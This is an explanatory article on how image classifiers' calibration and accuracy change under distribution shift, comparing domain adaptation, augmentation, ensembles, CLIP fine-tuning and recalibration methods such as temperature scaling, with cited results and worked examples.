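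This finding matters for studies that measure robustness by how stable a network's output is. For instance, *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures how far changes such as blur and compression move a picture's representation inside a network. By this measure, vision transformers were generally more robust than ResNets, and larger versions of CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions, were generally less robust than smaller ones. The second result does not necessarily contradict Minderer and colleagues' finding that larger models held up better, because the two studies measured different things. The satellite encoders show that a representation can change very little while both accuracy and calibration get much worse.

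Developers of satellite models have had little chance to notice such problems. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers presenting these models, and none reported ECE, a Brier score or any other measure of calibration. In these papers, "calibration" meant adjusting the satellite's sensors.

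## Training and adaptation methods that affect the two differently

A change in training can alter a model's accuracy, its confidence or both. If both rise but confidence rises more, an already overconfident model becomes more accurate but less well calibrated. Several popular methods have this effect, and a few have the opposite one.

### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation trains a model on labelled data from the old source together with unlabelled data from the new one. A hospital with a new scanner could start as soon as it had some images, without waiting for diagnoses. The training objective usually has two parts:

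total loss = classification loss on labelled old data + λ × difference between old and new features

Features are the numbers a network computes from an image before it picks a class, and λ sets the weight of the second part. Some methods use a statistic to measure the difference between the two sets of features. Others train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish old features from new ones, while the main network learns to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart. If the two sets of features overlap, a classifier that works on the old images is more likely to work on the new ones.

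Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, tested how domain adaptation affects calibration. Their main data set, Office-Home, has 65 kinds of object in four styles: artistic pictures, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. They trained a ResNet-50 on one style and tested it on another, with and without domain adaptation, for all 12 combinations. Both accuracy and ECE rose from the unadapted network to the newest adaptation method. They found the same pattern on a second collection of objects and in the move from ImageNet photographs to sketches. The comparison with the unadapted network is in graphs, which show the direction of the change more clearly than its size.

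They do give figures for the adapted networks. These are for CDAN, a method whose discriminator also sees the classifier's predictions:

| Trained on → tested on | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic → clip art | 49.4% | 40.2 points | 89.6% |
| Clip art → artistic | 57.6% | 35.8 points | 93.4% |
| Clip art → product | 70.1% | 23.5 points | 93.6% |
| Artistic → real-world | 75.5% | 17.8 points | 93.3% |
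| Real-world → product | 80.7% | 14.5 points | 95.2% |

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals mean confidence if a network is overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, mean confidence with CDAN is almost as high on the hardest task as on the easiest. It is between about 90% and 95% in all nine combinations listed for CDAN, while accuracy ranges from 49% to 81%.

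A likely reason is that the second part of the loss makes the features of new images resemble those of training images, but not necessarily those of the right class. If a clip-art bed ends up with the features of a photographed sofa, the network will classify it as a sofa with high confidence. The satellite encoders in the previous section may have failed similarly, since their output for a cloudy image stayed close to their output for a clear one.

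Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, had the opposite effect. On the shift from artistic pictures to clip art, it reduced ECE from 40.2 to 33.1 points but also accuracy from 49.4% to 47.2%.

Developers can recover part of the lost calibration without giving up the extra accuracy, because temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same number, which leaves its answers unchanged. Wang and colleagues propose a version that fits the temperature on labelled old images but gives more weight to those that resemble the new ones. For another adaptation method, MDD, average ECE over six combinations was 22.7 points before any correction, 17.5 with ordinary temperature scaling and 11.6 with the weighted version. Fitting the temperature on labels from the new style, which would not normally be available, reduced it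 to 6.1.

Ordinary temperature scaling was less dependable on text, where it increased ECE in four of 12 cases when models were moved between Amazon reviews of different kinds of product. The weighted version assumes covariate shift, and the team warns that it may fail when the two sources remain very different after adaptation or when either data set is small.

### Minimising entropy at test time

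Another approach keeps adapting a model while it is in use, with no labels and often no access to the original training data. It adjusts some of the model's parameters, such as the scales and offsets in its normalisation layers, to reduce the entropy of its predictions on each new batch:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ × log pₖ

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class has a probability of 100%, so minimizing entropy directly rewards confidence.

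The effect on a single prediction follows from the formula. If zₖ is the raw score for class k, a small step that reduces entropy changes that score in proportion to

pₖ × (log pₖ + H)

A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% for three classes has an entropy of 0.90. The changes are proportional to +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, so the leading class gains and the other two lose. The leading class can never lose under this rule, because its log pₖ is always at least −H. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so the changes are the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

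Accuracy can still improve, because all the predictions share the same parameters. Suppose a new camera makes every picture slightly darker and the model still gets most of them right. A parameter change that compensates for the darkness will make the model more certain of those right answers, and it may also correct some doubtful ones. If the model gets most pictures wrong, the same process can reinforce its errors.

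A model can lower its entropy by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. Multiplying all of its logits by 2 turns a two-class prediction of 70% into 84% and lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.43 nats, without changing any of its answers. At zero entropy, the model gives every answer 100% confidence, so its ECE equals its error rate. A model that assigns every image to the same class with full confidence also has zero entropy.

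Falling entropy is therefore no evidence that adaptation is working. For example, if accuracy rose from 60% to 65% while mean confidence rose from 70% to 85%, the model would be more accurate, but the gap between its confidence and accuracy would have doubled from 10 to 20 points. How much the gap changes in a real model depends on which parameters adaptation can change and how long it runs, so developers need some labelled data from the shifted distribution to measure it.

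### Data augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training images so that the model sees more variety. It requires no data from the new source. Some augmentation methods also change the labels, which affects the model's confidence more directly than changing the images does.

Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, such as 70% dog and 30% car, so the network learns to give less extreme probabilities. AugMix blends several randomly altered copies of one image and keeps that image's label.

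Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PIXMIX*, compared these and other methods on several safety measures. Their own method, PixMix, blends training images with pictures from a set of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic pictures that strongly activate particular neurons in a network. It adds or multiplies these pictures, along with altered copies of the training image, into the image up to four times and keeps the original label.

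The next table shows some of their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C (artificially damaged photographs) and ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions). Lower is better in every column. The calibration error is the root-mean-square version, which counts large differences between confidence and accuracy more heavily than ECE does because it squares the difference in each bin. SIN trains on images repainted in other styles.

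| Training method | Mean corruption error | Calibration error on damaged photographs | Error on renditions | Calibration error on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.2% | 12.0 points | 63.8% | 19.7 points |
| Mixup | 72.7% | 7.3 points | 62.3% | 44.6 points |
| Adversarial training | 92.6% | 10.2 points | 65.2% | 10.2 points |
| AugMix | 71.0% | 9.2 points | 61.7% | 13.2 points |
| SIN | 70.9% | 6.5 points | 58.5% | 16.2 points |
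| PixMix | 65.8% | 6.3 points | 60.1% | 11.0 points |

Mixup improved both accuracy and calibration on the damaged photographs in ImageNet-C. On renditions, it reduced the error rate slightly but more than doubled the calibration error. A developer who had tested calibration only on ImageNet-C would have expected it to improve on renditions too. Calibration error has no sign, so it can't be used to tell whether the network was overconfident or underconfident on renditions.

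Adversarial training increased the error rate on both shifted sets but improved calibration on both. On ordinary photographs, it raised the error rate from 23.9% to 45.5% and the calibration error from 5.6 to 15.5 points.

On CIFAR-10, Mixup raised the calibration error on clean images from 6.4 to 12.5 points and reduced it on corrupted images from 22.7 to 12.1. Mixup would have this effect if it lowered the model's confidence in general. The underconfident ConvNeXt in the previous section showed a similar pattern.

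Methods can also rank differently on robustness and calibration. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, AugMix had a lower error rate than Mixup (35.4% against 48.0%) but a higher calibration error (18.8 points against 13.0).

Outlier exposure, which trains a network to be uncertain about unrelated images, mostly affected confidence. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it reduced calibration error from 22.7 to 13.0 points, while the error rate fell only from 26.4% to 25.1%. It also detected unrelated data best, with an AUROC of 98.4%, compared with 91.9% for ordinary training and 88.2% for Mixup.

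PixMix improved on ordinary training in every column of the table and on undamaged photographs, so robustness can improve without making calibration worse. However, SIN made fewer mistakes than PixMix on renditions. The choice of pictures to mix in also involved a small trade-off. On CIFAR-100, mixing in only feature visualisations gave a lower error rate on damaged pictures than mixing in only fractals (30.3% against 32.3%) but a higher calibration error (9.9 points against 8.7).

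The comparison may be unfair to AugMix. Hendrycks and colleagues ran it without an extra loss that encourages similar predictions for differently altered copies of an image, because that loss requires at least three times as much memory.

### Augmentation and natural shifts

AugMix's gains on artificially damaged images may not carry over to natural shifts, since Taori and colleagues found only a weak link between robustness to the two. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* proposes a different way of altering the training images and tests it on both kinds of shift.

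The method removes fine detail, such as noise and texture, from a random share of the training images in each epoch (one pass through the training data). It is based on the premise that distribution shifts mostly change this detail and that networks become overconfident because they rely on it. The method splits each of these images into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, expresses each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amounts of these patterns as JPEG compression does, which removes mostly fine patterns.

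Filtering removes fine detail that can be useful on in-distribution data. The more strongly the researchers filtered the images, the more underconfident the network became on that data. The usual remedy, adding a calibration penalty to the loss, requires choosing the penalty's weight.

The researchers instead compare two gradients at each training step. One, g_main, belongs to the main loss on the mixture of filtered and unfiltered images. The other, g_cal, belongs to a smooth version of ECE on unfiltered images only. If the two point in broadly the same direction (g_main · g_cal ≥ 0), training proceeds as usual. Otherwise, the method removes the part of the main gradient that would make calibration worse:

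g_final = g_main − (g_main · g_cal / |g_cal|²) × g_cal

For example, if g_main is (2, −1) and g_cal is (0, 1), the second component of g_main conflicts with calibration, so g_final is (2, 0). The network still learns in the first direction, and a sufficiently small step leaves the calibration loss almost unchanged.

This guarantee covers only calibration on the original training images. Whether calibration improves on shifted data depends on the premise about fine detail, which seems reasonable for noise or a new microscope but less so for a change in which animals live near a camera trap. On the tumour slides of Camelyon17, the paper reports a 40% reduction in a version of ECE with adaptive bins. The filter and the gradient correction may not account for all of that reduction, because the main loss is also designed to discourage both overconfidence and underconfidence.

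### Two improvements that can cancel out

Ensembles and augmentation can each improve calibration and still harm it when developers use them together, as Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2021) found in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. An ensemble trains several networks separately and averages their probabilities. The average for any class can't exceed the average of the networks' highest probabilities, so

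confidence of the ensemble ≤ mean confidence of its members

An ensemble's confidence equals the mean confidence of its members only when all the members choose the same class. Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives "cat" a probability of 90% while another gives "dog" 70%. Their mean confidence is 80%, but the ensemble gives "cat" a probability of (90% + 30%) / 2 = 60%.

Ensembles are usually more accurate than their members as well, so accuracy rises while confidence falls. That helps an overconfident network, but not one that Mixup has already corrected. In this invented example, the combination has the best accuracy of the four and is more than three times as far from calibration as either method alone:

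| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 75% | 85% | +10 points |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 77% | 79% | +2 points |
| One network with Mixup | 76% | 77% | +1 point |
| Ensemble of networks with Mixup | 78% | 71% | −7 points |

If a shift then raised confidence relative to accuracy by 7 points in all four, only the last would have no gap between confidence and accuracy. A combination that harms calibration on familiar data may therefore improve it on shifted data.

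### Fine-tuning a vision-language model

CLIP can classify photographs without any training on the task, by checking which class description best matches each picture. Fine-tuning it on labelled photographs improves accuracy on similar photographs but can damage its calibration on others. *Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) aims to improve both accuracy and calibration on shifted data without training on any shifted data.

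They started with a theorem about two-class problems. Let h(x) be the predicted probability of the positive class and c(x) the actual share of positives among cases with the same prediction. The theorem gives two inequalities with the same right-hand side B:

calibration error on new data ≤ B

mean of (h − y)² on new data + mean of c² on new data − 1 ≤ B

B = calibration error on old data + d / σ_min + Δ + sampling error

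The mean of (h − y)² is the Brier score, which the team uses as the classification error. The mean of c² is called sharpness and is high when the model separates positive from negative cases well. Δ is the lowest total error that a single model of the chosen kind could reach on the old and new data. Training can't reduce Δ, so the method tries to reduce the first two terms of B.

The second term depends on how much the features duplicate one another. Here d is the number of features, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after each feature has been scaled to a variance of 1. For two features with correlation r ≥ 0, σ_min is 1 − r, so the term is 2 when they are uncorrelated and 20 when r is 0.9. Roughly speaking, a model that relies on many near-copies of the same feature is vulnerable if those copies diverge on new data.

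The training method, which the team calls CaRot, has three parts.

- A contrastive loss trains CLIP to match each picture with a text description of its class, much as in its original training.
- A penalty, ‖WᵀW − I‖², pushes the last matrix W of the image encoder towards orthogonality. This discourages duplicate features and should make σ_min larger.
- Self-distillation trains the model to match the probabilities of a slowly changing copy of itself. At each update late in training, the copy keeps 90% of its own weights and takes 10% from the current model. Its probabilities are softer than ordinary labels and vary with the difficulty of the picture, which reduces overconfidence.

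The team fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five shifted datasets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet (photographs of objects) and a set of sketches. LP-FT trains the final layer before the rest of the network, FLYP uses only the contrastive loss, and Lipsum-FT adds a penalty that helps preserve CLIP's original links between images and text.

| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet | Accuracy on shifted sets | ECE on shifted sets |
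|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 68.3% | 5.7 points | 58.4% | 7.4 points |
| Standard fine-tuning | 81.5% | 8.8 points | 57.5% | 21.9 points |
| LP-FT | 82.5% | 5.1 points | 59.9% | 14.7 points |
| FLYP | 82.7% | 6.4 points | 59.4% | 18.4 points |
| Lipsum-FT | 83.3% | 3.8 points | 61.0% | 9.1 points |
| CaRot | 83.1% | 4.7 points | 62.6% | 7.9 points |

LP-FT and FLYP made CLIP slightly more accurate on the shifted sets, but LP-FT roughly doubled its ECE there and FLYP raised it more. LP-FT lowered ECE on ImageNet, so testing only on ImageNet would not have revealed the increase under shift.

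CaRot had the best accuracy on the shifted sets and the lowest ECE of the fine-tuned models, though its ECE was slightly higher than CLIP's without fine-tuning. The result was similar with a larger CLIP model. With a smaller, ResNet-based model, CaRot barely changed accuracy on the shifted sets (42.5% to 42.7%) but raised ECE from about 10 to 17 points.

Much of CaRot's advantage in calibration also disappears after temperature scaling on ImageNet. The scaling reduced LP-FT's ECE on the shifted sets from 14.7 to 9.8 points but increased CaRot's from 7.9 to 9.3. CaRot is thus a real example of the problem described earlier, where correcting confidence on the original data makes it worse on shifted data. CaRot keeps its advantage in accuracy because temperature scaling doesn't change a model's answers.

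Another simple method, averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, moved FLYP ahead of CaRot alone in accuracy on the shifted sets. FLYP with averaging reached 63.4%, but its ECE was 15.3 points.

### Why a shared bound does not link the two errors

An upper bound limits how large an error can be, but lowering the bound doesn't necessarily lower the error. If the bound B fell from 0.30 to 0.20, the calibration error could still rise from 0.05 to 0.15. Lowering B would guarantee a reduction in both errors only if both were already close to it.

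Under the theorem's definitions, scaling every feature to a variance of 1 makes the average singular value equal to 1. The smallest one is then at most 1, so d / σ_min is at least d, the number of features. Models like CLIP have hundreds of features, so this term is at least in the hundreds, whereas neither left-hand side can exceed 1. The bound is therefore always true but can't guarantee any particular level of accuracy or calibration. It is more useful as a source of ideas for training.

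The second inequality is also less informative about classification than it appears. Oh and colleagues derive it from the decomposition of the Brier score, in which classification error equals calibration error plus a constant minus sharpness. Classification error plus sharpness therefore equals calibration error plus a constant. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of positive and negative cases. A perfect classifier has a classification error of 0 and a sharpness of 0.5, so the left-hand side of the inequality is 0 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. A model that always answers 50% has a classification error of 0.25 and a sharpness of 0.25, which also gives −0.5, so the inequality does not distinguish between the two models.

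The theorem also covers only shifts in which the distribution of each individual feature stays the same and only the relations between features change. It assumes that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional normal distribution and that the model is a sum of functions of single features.

The team's experiments give some support to the idea behind the bound. In 111 small networks trained on artificial data, the two trainable terms, measured on old data, correlated strongly with both classification error and calibration error (ECE) on new data. But the network with the lower classification error didn't always have the lower ECE. The best networks trained with only the orthogonality penalty had a lower classification error on new data than the best ones trained with only self-distillation (0.193 against 0.217), but a higher ECE (17.8 points against 17.2).

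The CLIP experiments show the contributions more clearly. All four versions below use the contrastive loss:

| Added to the contrastive loss | ECE on ImageNet | Accuracy on shifted sets | ECE on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.35 points | 59.40% | 18.36 points |
| Orthogonality penalty | 6.51 points | 59.51% | 18.03 points |
| Self-distillation | 5.23 points | 62.28% | 7.72 points |
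| Both | 4.70 points | 62.55% | 7.91 points |

Self-distillation accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Label smoothing, a simpler way to soften labels, reduced ECE on the shifted sets to 12.6 points when used instead, but left accuracy at 59.6%. Adding the orthogonality penalty to self-distillation improved ECE on ImageNet and should have increased σ_min, so both trainable terms of B probably improved. On the shifted sets, accuracy rose slightly and ECE got slightly worse, but both changes are small enough to be chance.

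Varying the weight of self-distillation had a larger effect. Raising it from 1 to 1.5 worsened ECE from 3.9 to 4.7 points on ImageNet but improved it from 10.0 to 7.9 on the shifted sets. At a weight of 2, ECE rose to 6.3 points on ImageNet and barely changed, at 7.8, on the shifted sets. Stronger self-distillation may simply have lowered confidence on all the datasets, to below the best level for ImageNet but closer to the right level for the shifted sets.

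## Recalibrating a model that will meet shifted data

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence after training, so developers can use it on a model that they can't retrain. It requires labelled data, which developers usually have only from the old source. The most common method, temperature scaling, leaves accuracy unchanged, but an adjustment that improves calibration on in-distribution data can worsen it on shifted data, and vice versa.

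### How temperature scaling works

A classifier computes a raw score zₖ for each class k and converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number T:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

To fit T, developers

1. set aside labelled examples that the model did not train on,
2. run the model on them and store the raw scores,
3. find the T that minimises −Σᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the correct class for example i, and
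4. use that T for every later input.

If the scores for three classes are 2, 1 and 0, the leading class has a probability of 67% at T = 1, 51% at T = 2 and 87% at T = 0.5. It leads in all three cases, because dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order. Accuracy is therefore the same as before on every data set, and so is every measure of robustness based on accuracy. (This assumes that the model answers with the most probable class. A hospital that flags every X-ray with a pneumonia probability above 20% would have to move its cut-off too.)

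Model A from the first section had an accuracy of 80% and a confidence of 95%. With two classes, confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, which is 2.94 for a confidence of 95%. Dividing the scores by T = 2.12 lowers the confidence to 80%, so A is calibrated. Suppose the hospital then changes its scanner again and accuracy falls to 60%, while the difference between the scores stays the same. Confidence stays at 80%, so A is overconfident by 20 points. The right T is now 7.3, but the hospital can't calculate that from the old X-rays.

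An overconfident model gets a T above 1, which lowers its confidence on all inputs. This usually helps on shifted data too, because shifts tend to raise confidence relative to accuracy. An underconfident model gets a T below 1, which raises its confidence on all inputs and can make it overconfident after a shift.

### The 2019 comparison

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues compared temperature scaling with an ordinary network and five other methods. Three of these were an ensemble of ten networks, Monte Carlo dropout, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution for each of a network's weights instead of a single value. The other two applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

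They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the photographs in 16 ways, each at five severities. They also used rotated and displaced handwritten digits, and 37 million online adverts for which a network predicts whether someone will click. To shift the advert data, they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones.

On photographs, the methods had similarly low ECE at low severities. As severity increased, ECE rose significantly with temperature scaling, and ensembles did better than the other methods. The table shows the median and upper quartile of ECE across all the shifted versions of each data set. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

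| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile | Adverts median | Adverts upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 12.7 points | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

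On photographs, temperature scaling was better than no correction, but it left the network badly calibrated on the harder versions. On the adverts, it worsened both ECE and the Brier score. A fitted temperature below 1 would have this effect.

Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals at medium and high severities, so the ensemble's advantage on photographs did not come simply from having more parameters. Five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles, though running five takes five times as much compute as running one. On the adverts, ensembles had the best AUC and Brier score at most levels of shift but only middling ECE, and dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

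Ovadia and colleagues also tested a text classifier on "shifted" posts from ten newsgroups that were not among its classes. Uncertainty on these posts rose consistently with ensembles but did not rise significantly with temperature scaling.

### Recalibrating an underconfident model

The newer image models that Hekler and colleagues tested in 2025 are underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so correcting them means raising their confidence. They fitted each correction on 10% of the ImageNet validation photographs and tested it on the rest and on the shifted versions.

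On ordinary photographs, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4 points to 1.6 and the older ViT's from 3.8 to 2.1. ConvNeXt, which had been clearly worse calibrated than the ViT, became slightly better calibrated.

Recalibration still helped the newer models under mild corruption, but the benefit shrank as severity increased. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 1.8 points at the fourth severity and 3.4 points at the fifth, compared with no correction. The three other methods tested also worsened EVA's calibration at these severities. On ImageNetV2, a much milder shift, recalibration still worsened EVA's calibration but improved ConvNeXt's. On ImageNet-A, it worsened both. The older ResNet-50 and ViT improved on both datasets, as one would expect if they had started out overconfident.

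EVA's developers would therefore have to choose between good calibration on familiar photographs and better calibration on heavily corrupted ones. After recalibration, the newer models still had lower ECE than the older ones, even under severe shifts, so this trade-off is not a reason to use an older model.

Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, and spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve, are more flexible than temperature scaling and did better on ordinary photographs. Their advantage shrank as the shift became more severe, and temperature scaling did better for the ViT at the highest severity. This is probably because a flexible curve fits details of the old data that don't carry over to the shifted data. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable methods when Hekler and colleagues tested recalibration without a shift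 on the four medical data sets.

### Adding unrelated images to the calibration data

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) tested recalibration on real shifts in eight tasks. Four tasks use medical images: chest X-rays from another collection, retina photographs from other countries, mammograms from other scanners and tumour slides with different staining. The other four use camera-trap photographs from new places, two sets of everyday photographs with new subgroups in each class, and a set that replaces photographs with drawings, paintings and clip art.

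The researchers trained six architectures from scratch and fine-tuned four or five foundation models, which are networks that others had already trained on very large image collections. They used five training losses for each, producing 420 models in total, and combined the losses with ten recalibration methods.

Energy-based calibration gives each input its own temperature. It computes an energy, −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), from the input's raw scores zₖ, and sets a higher temperature when that energy is more typical of the model's wrong answers than of its right ones. In the original experiments, the calibration data also included pictures of textures, such as fabric or stone, as examples that the model should be unsure about. The reported results on artificial corruptions were excellent, but the other methods had not used the extra pictures, so it was unclear whether the energy formula was responsible.

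To find out, Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same pictures to the other methods. For temperature scaling, they

1. added texture pictures equal to about 10% of the labelled calibration set,
2. labelled each one with a probability of 1/C for each of the C classes, and
3. fitted T to the combined set as usual.

For single models, the methods that used texture pictures had the best calibration on shifted data across all eight tasks, whatever the training loss. When every method used the pictures, the methods did not differ significantly, so the pictures mattered more than the energy formula. Temperature scaling with texture pictures was the most consistent across tasks. The pictures also helped on medical tasks, even though textures look nothing like X-rays or tumour slides.

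That is less surprising given that temperature scaling fits only T, so the pictures can help only by changing T. They raise it whenever the model is overconfident about them. Suppose model A is as confident about textures as about X-rays. Without the pictures, temperature scaling sets its confidence to 80%. If the pictures add 10% to the calibration data, confidence falls to (0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.1, or about 77%. A is then underconfident by 3 points on familiar X-rays, but it will be 3 points less overconfident after a shift. The pictures contain no information about the new scanner, but they provide a general allowance for a possible fall in accuracy.

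Five of the eight tasks showed a trade-off between calibration on in-distribution data and calibration on shifted data, and in some of them the texture pictures substantially raised in-distribution ECE. The right number of pictures also varied between tasks. Roschewitz and colleagues chose 10% after comparing ECE on both in-distribution and shifted data. Developers with no labels from the new source couldn't make that comparison, so they might get somewhat worse results.

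Density-aware calibration is designed to improve calibration under shift by adjusting the temperature according to how far the network's internal representation of an input is from those of familiar examples. It helped considerably on mammograms, but it made some models worse on tumour slides and had little effect on many other tasks.

### Training a model to need no recalibration

Roschewitz and colleagues also looked for a training loss that gives good calibration without any later correction. Label smoothing replaces the usual label y, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, with

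(1 − λ) × y + λ / C

They used λ = 0.05, so in a task with five classes, the label for the right class is 0.96 and the others are 0.01 each. Entropy regularisation subtracts α × H(p) from the loss, where H(p) is the entropy of the prediction and α = 0.1. This rewards uncertainty, whereas the test-time adaptation in the previous section rewards confidence.

Without recalibration, models trained from scratch with both methods had the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score in six. On the two sets of everyday photographs with new subgroups, their ECE was half that of models trained with the standard loss. Neither method alone was as consistent. Accuracy was similar for all five losses, so combining the methods did not generally reduce robustness. For fine-tuned foundation models, the combination was best on shifted data in six tasks but often worse on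 in-distribution data.

After recalibration, no special loss was consistently better than the standard one, so a developer who can recalibrate doesn't need a special loss. The combination without recalibration did not differ significantly from recalibration with texture pictures, which makes sense if both work by lowering confidence.

Models fine-tuned from a foundation model were considerably better calibrated on shifted data than those trained from scratch, and more accurate. Recalibration still improved the fine-tuned models.

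### Why the advice changes for ensembles

Roschewitz and colleagues then built ensembles from random groups of three models. With every recalibration method, the ensembles were better calibrated on shifted data than their members. The texture pictures had helped single models, but they often worsened the calibration of ensembles on shifted data, notably for retina photographs, mammograms and tumour slides, and worsened it even more on in-distribution data.

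Temperature scaling each member before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted data than scaling the ensemble afterward. On in-distribution data, scaling afterward was better in five tasks.

Roschewitz and colleagues don't explain these results, but part of the cause may be that averaging lowers confidence, which also caused the problem with Mixup in the previous section. In this invented example, the members are calibrated and the ensemble is 82% accurate. A shift then lowers accuracy by 12 points and confidence by 5 points.

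| Recalibration | Old confidence | Old gap | New accuracy | New confidence | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished ensemble | 82% | 0 | 70% | 77% | +7 points |
| Each member | 76% | −6 points | 70% | 71% | +1 point |
| Each member, with textures | 72% | −10 points | 70% | 67% | −3 points |

Scaling the members leaves the ensemble underconfident at first, which offsets most of the shift's effect. Scaling the finished ensemble removes this offset, while adding texture pictures when scaling the members lowers confidence too far. This can't be the whole explanation, because textures should help when one scales the finished ensemble in the example, where the gap after the shift is +7 points, yet Roschewitz and colleagues found that they often did harm in that case too.

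One recommendation for ensembles is to fine-tune foundation models, recalibrate each one by scaling on in-distribution data, and then average their predictions. Developers who don't want to recalibrate can instead train the members with label smoothing and entropy regularisation. This improved the ensembles' calibration on shifted data in all eight tasks but often worsened it on in-distribution data.

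### Weighting old examples to resemble the new ones

The methods so far use no data from the new source, but developers often have unlabelled inputs from it. Pampari and Ermon use these inputs to decide how much weight to give each old labelled example.

Under covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same, so the new probability of any pair of input and label is the old one multiplied by

γ(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

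It follows that, for any loss ℓ,

average of ℓ(x, y) on new data = average of γ(x) × ℓ(x, y) on old data

Developers can therefore find the right T for the new data by minimising the weighted loss on old data. Model G from earlier gave 70% confidence to every answer but was right for 90% of fixed-scanner X-rays and 50% of portable ones. If portable X-rays rise from half of the total to 80%, they get a weight of 1.6 and the others get 0.4. Weighted accuracy on the old X-rays is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.58. Temperature scaling with these weights lowers G's confidence to 58%, which is its accuracy on the new mix.

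Recalibrating on weighted old data only works if the correct answer for each input has not changed, every kind of new input also occurs in the old data, and the weights are accurate. For images, developers have to estimate the weights. Pampari and Ermon do this by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, an old example to which it assigns an 80% probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

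Old and new images often have little overlap, which makes the weights extreme, so Pampari and Ermon compare features from inside the network instead. The features must then have the same relation to the correct answer in both sources, and a covariate shift in the images doesn't guarantee that.

The method worked well when the weights were known. In one test, a network had to distinguish two kinds of CIFAR-10 photographs, whose ratio changed from 1:4 to 4:1. ECE was 12.4 points with ordinary temperature scaling, 3.0 with weights and 2.7 with labels from the new data. (A change in class frequencies is strictly label shift, but the distinction hardly matters when each picture clearly shows its class.)

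Estimated weights were far less reliable. Compared with ordinary temperature scaling, weighting reduced ECE in six of the 12 moves between styles on Office-Home, the collection of objects in four styles, and increased it in the other six. For example, weighting lowered ECE from 7.9 to 6.4 points in the move from clip art to product pictures, but raised it from 3.8 to 8.5 in the move from product pictures to artistic ones. In five of the 12 moves, the network would have been better calibrated with no correction.

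### Calibrating to an estimate of the new accuracy

Penso and Goldberger (2024) argue in *Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* that weighting fails because it doesn't correct for lower accuracy on the new data. They used a network that others had adapted from artistic pictures to clip art, and sorted the artistic pictures into five groups by how much they resembled the clip art. The network was about equally accurate on every group, so giving more weight to the pictures most like clip art could not bring its accuracy on artistic pictures down to its accuracy on clip art.

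This is consistent with the formula from Pampari and Ermon, under which weighted accuracy on the old data equals accuracy on the new data if their assumptions hold. When the two differ, as they did here, either the weights are wrong or another assumption has failed.

Penso and Goldberger instead measure confidence directly on the new data, which requires no labels, and estimate only the accuracy. Their method

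1. measures accuracy on the old data, both overall and in bins of equal size by confidence,
2. estimates overall accuracy on the new data,
3. multiplies the old accuracy of every bin by the ratio of new to old overall accuracy, and
4. chooses the T that brings mean confidence in the new data's bins as close as possible to these estimates.

If accuracy was 90% on the old data and the estimate for the new data is 60%, the ratio is 2/3. A bin with an old accuracy of 99% then gets an estimate of 66%, and one with 75% gets 50%.

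To estimate overall accuracy on the new images, Penso and Goldberger mostly use a method that distorts the old images in 50 ways, measures how far each distortion moves the network's features and how much it lowers accuracy, and fits a straight line to the results. The line gives the estimated accuracy at the distance between the old and new images. A simpler method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old images above it equals the old accuracy. The share of new images above that threshold is the estimate of the new accuracy.

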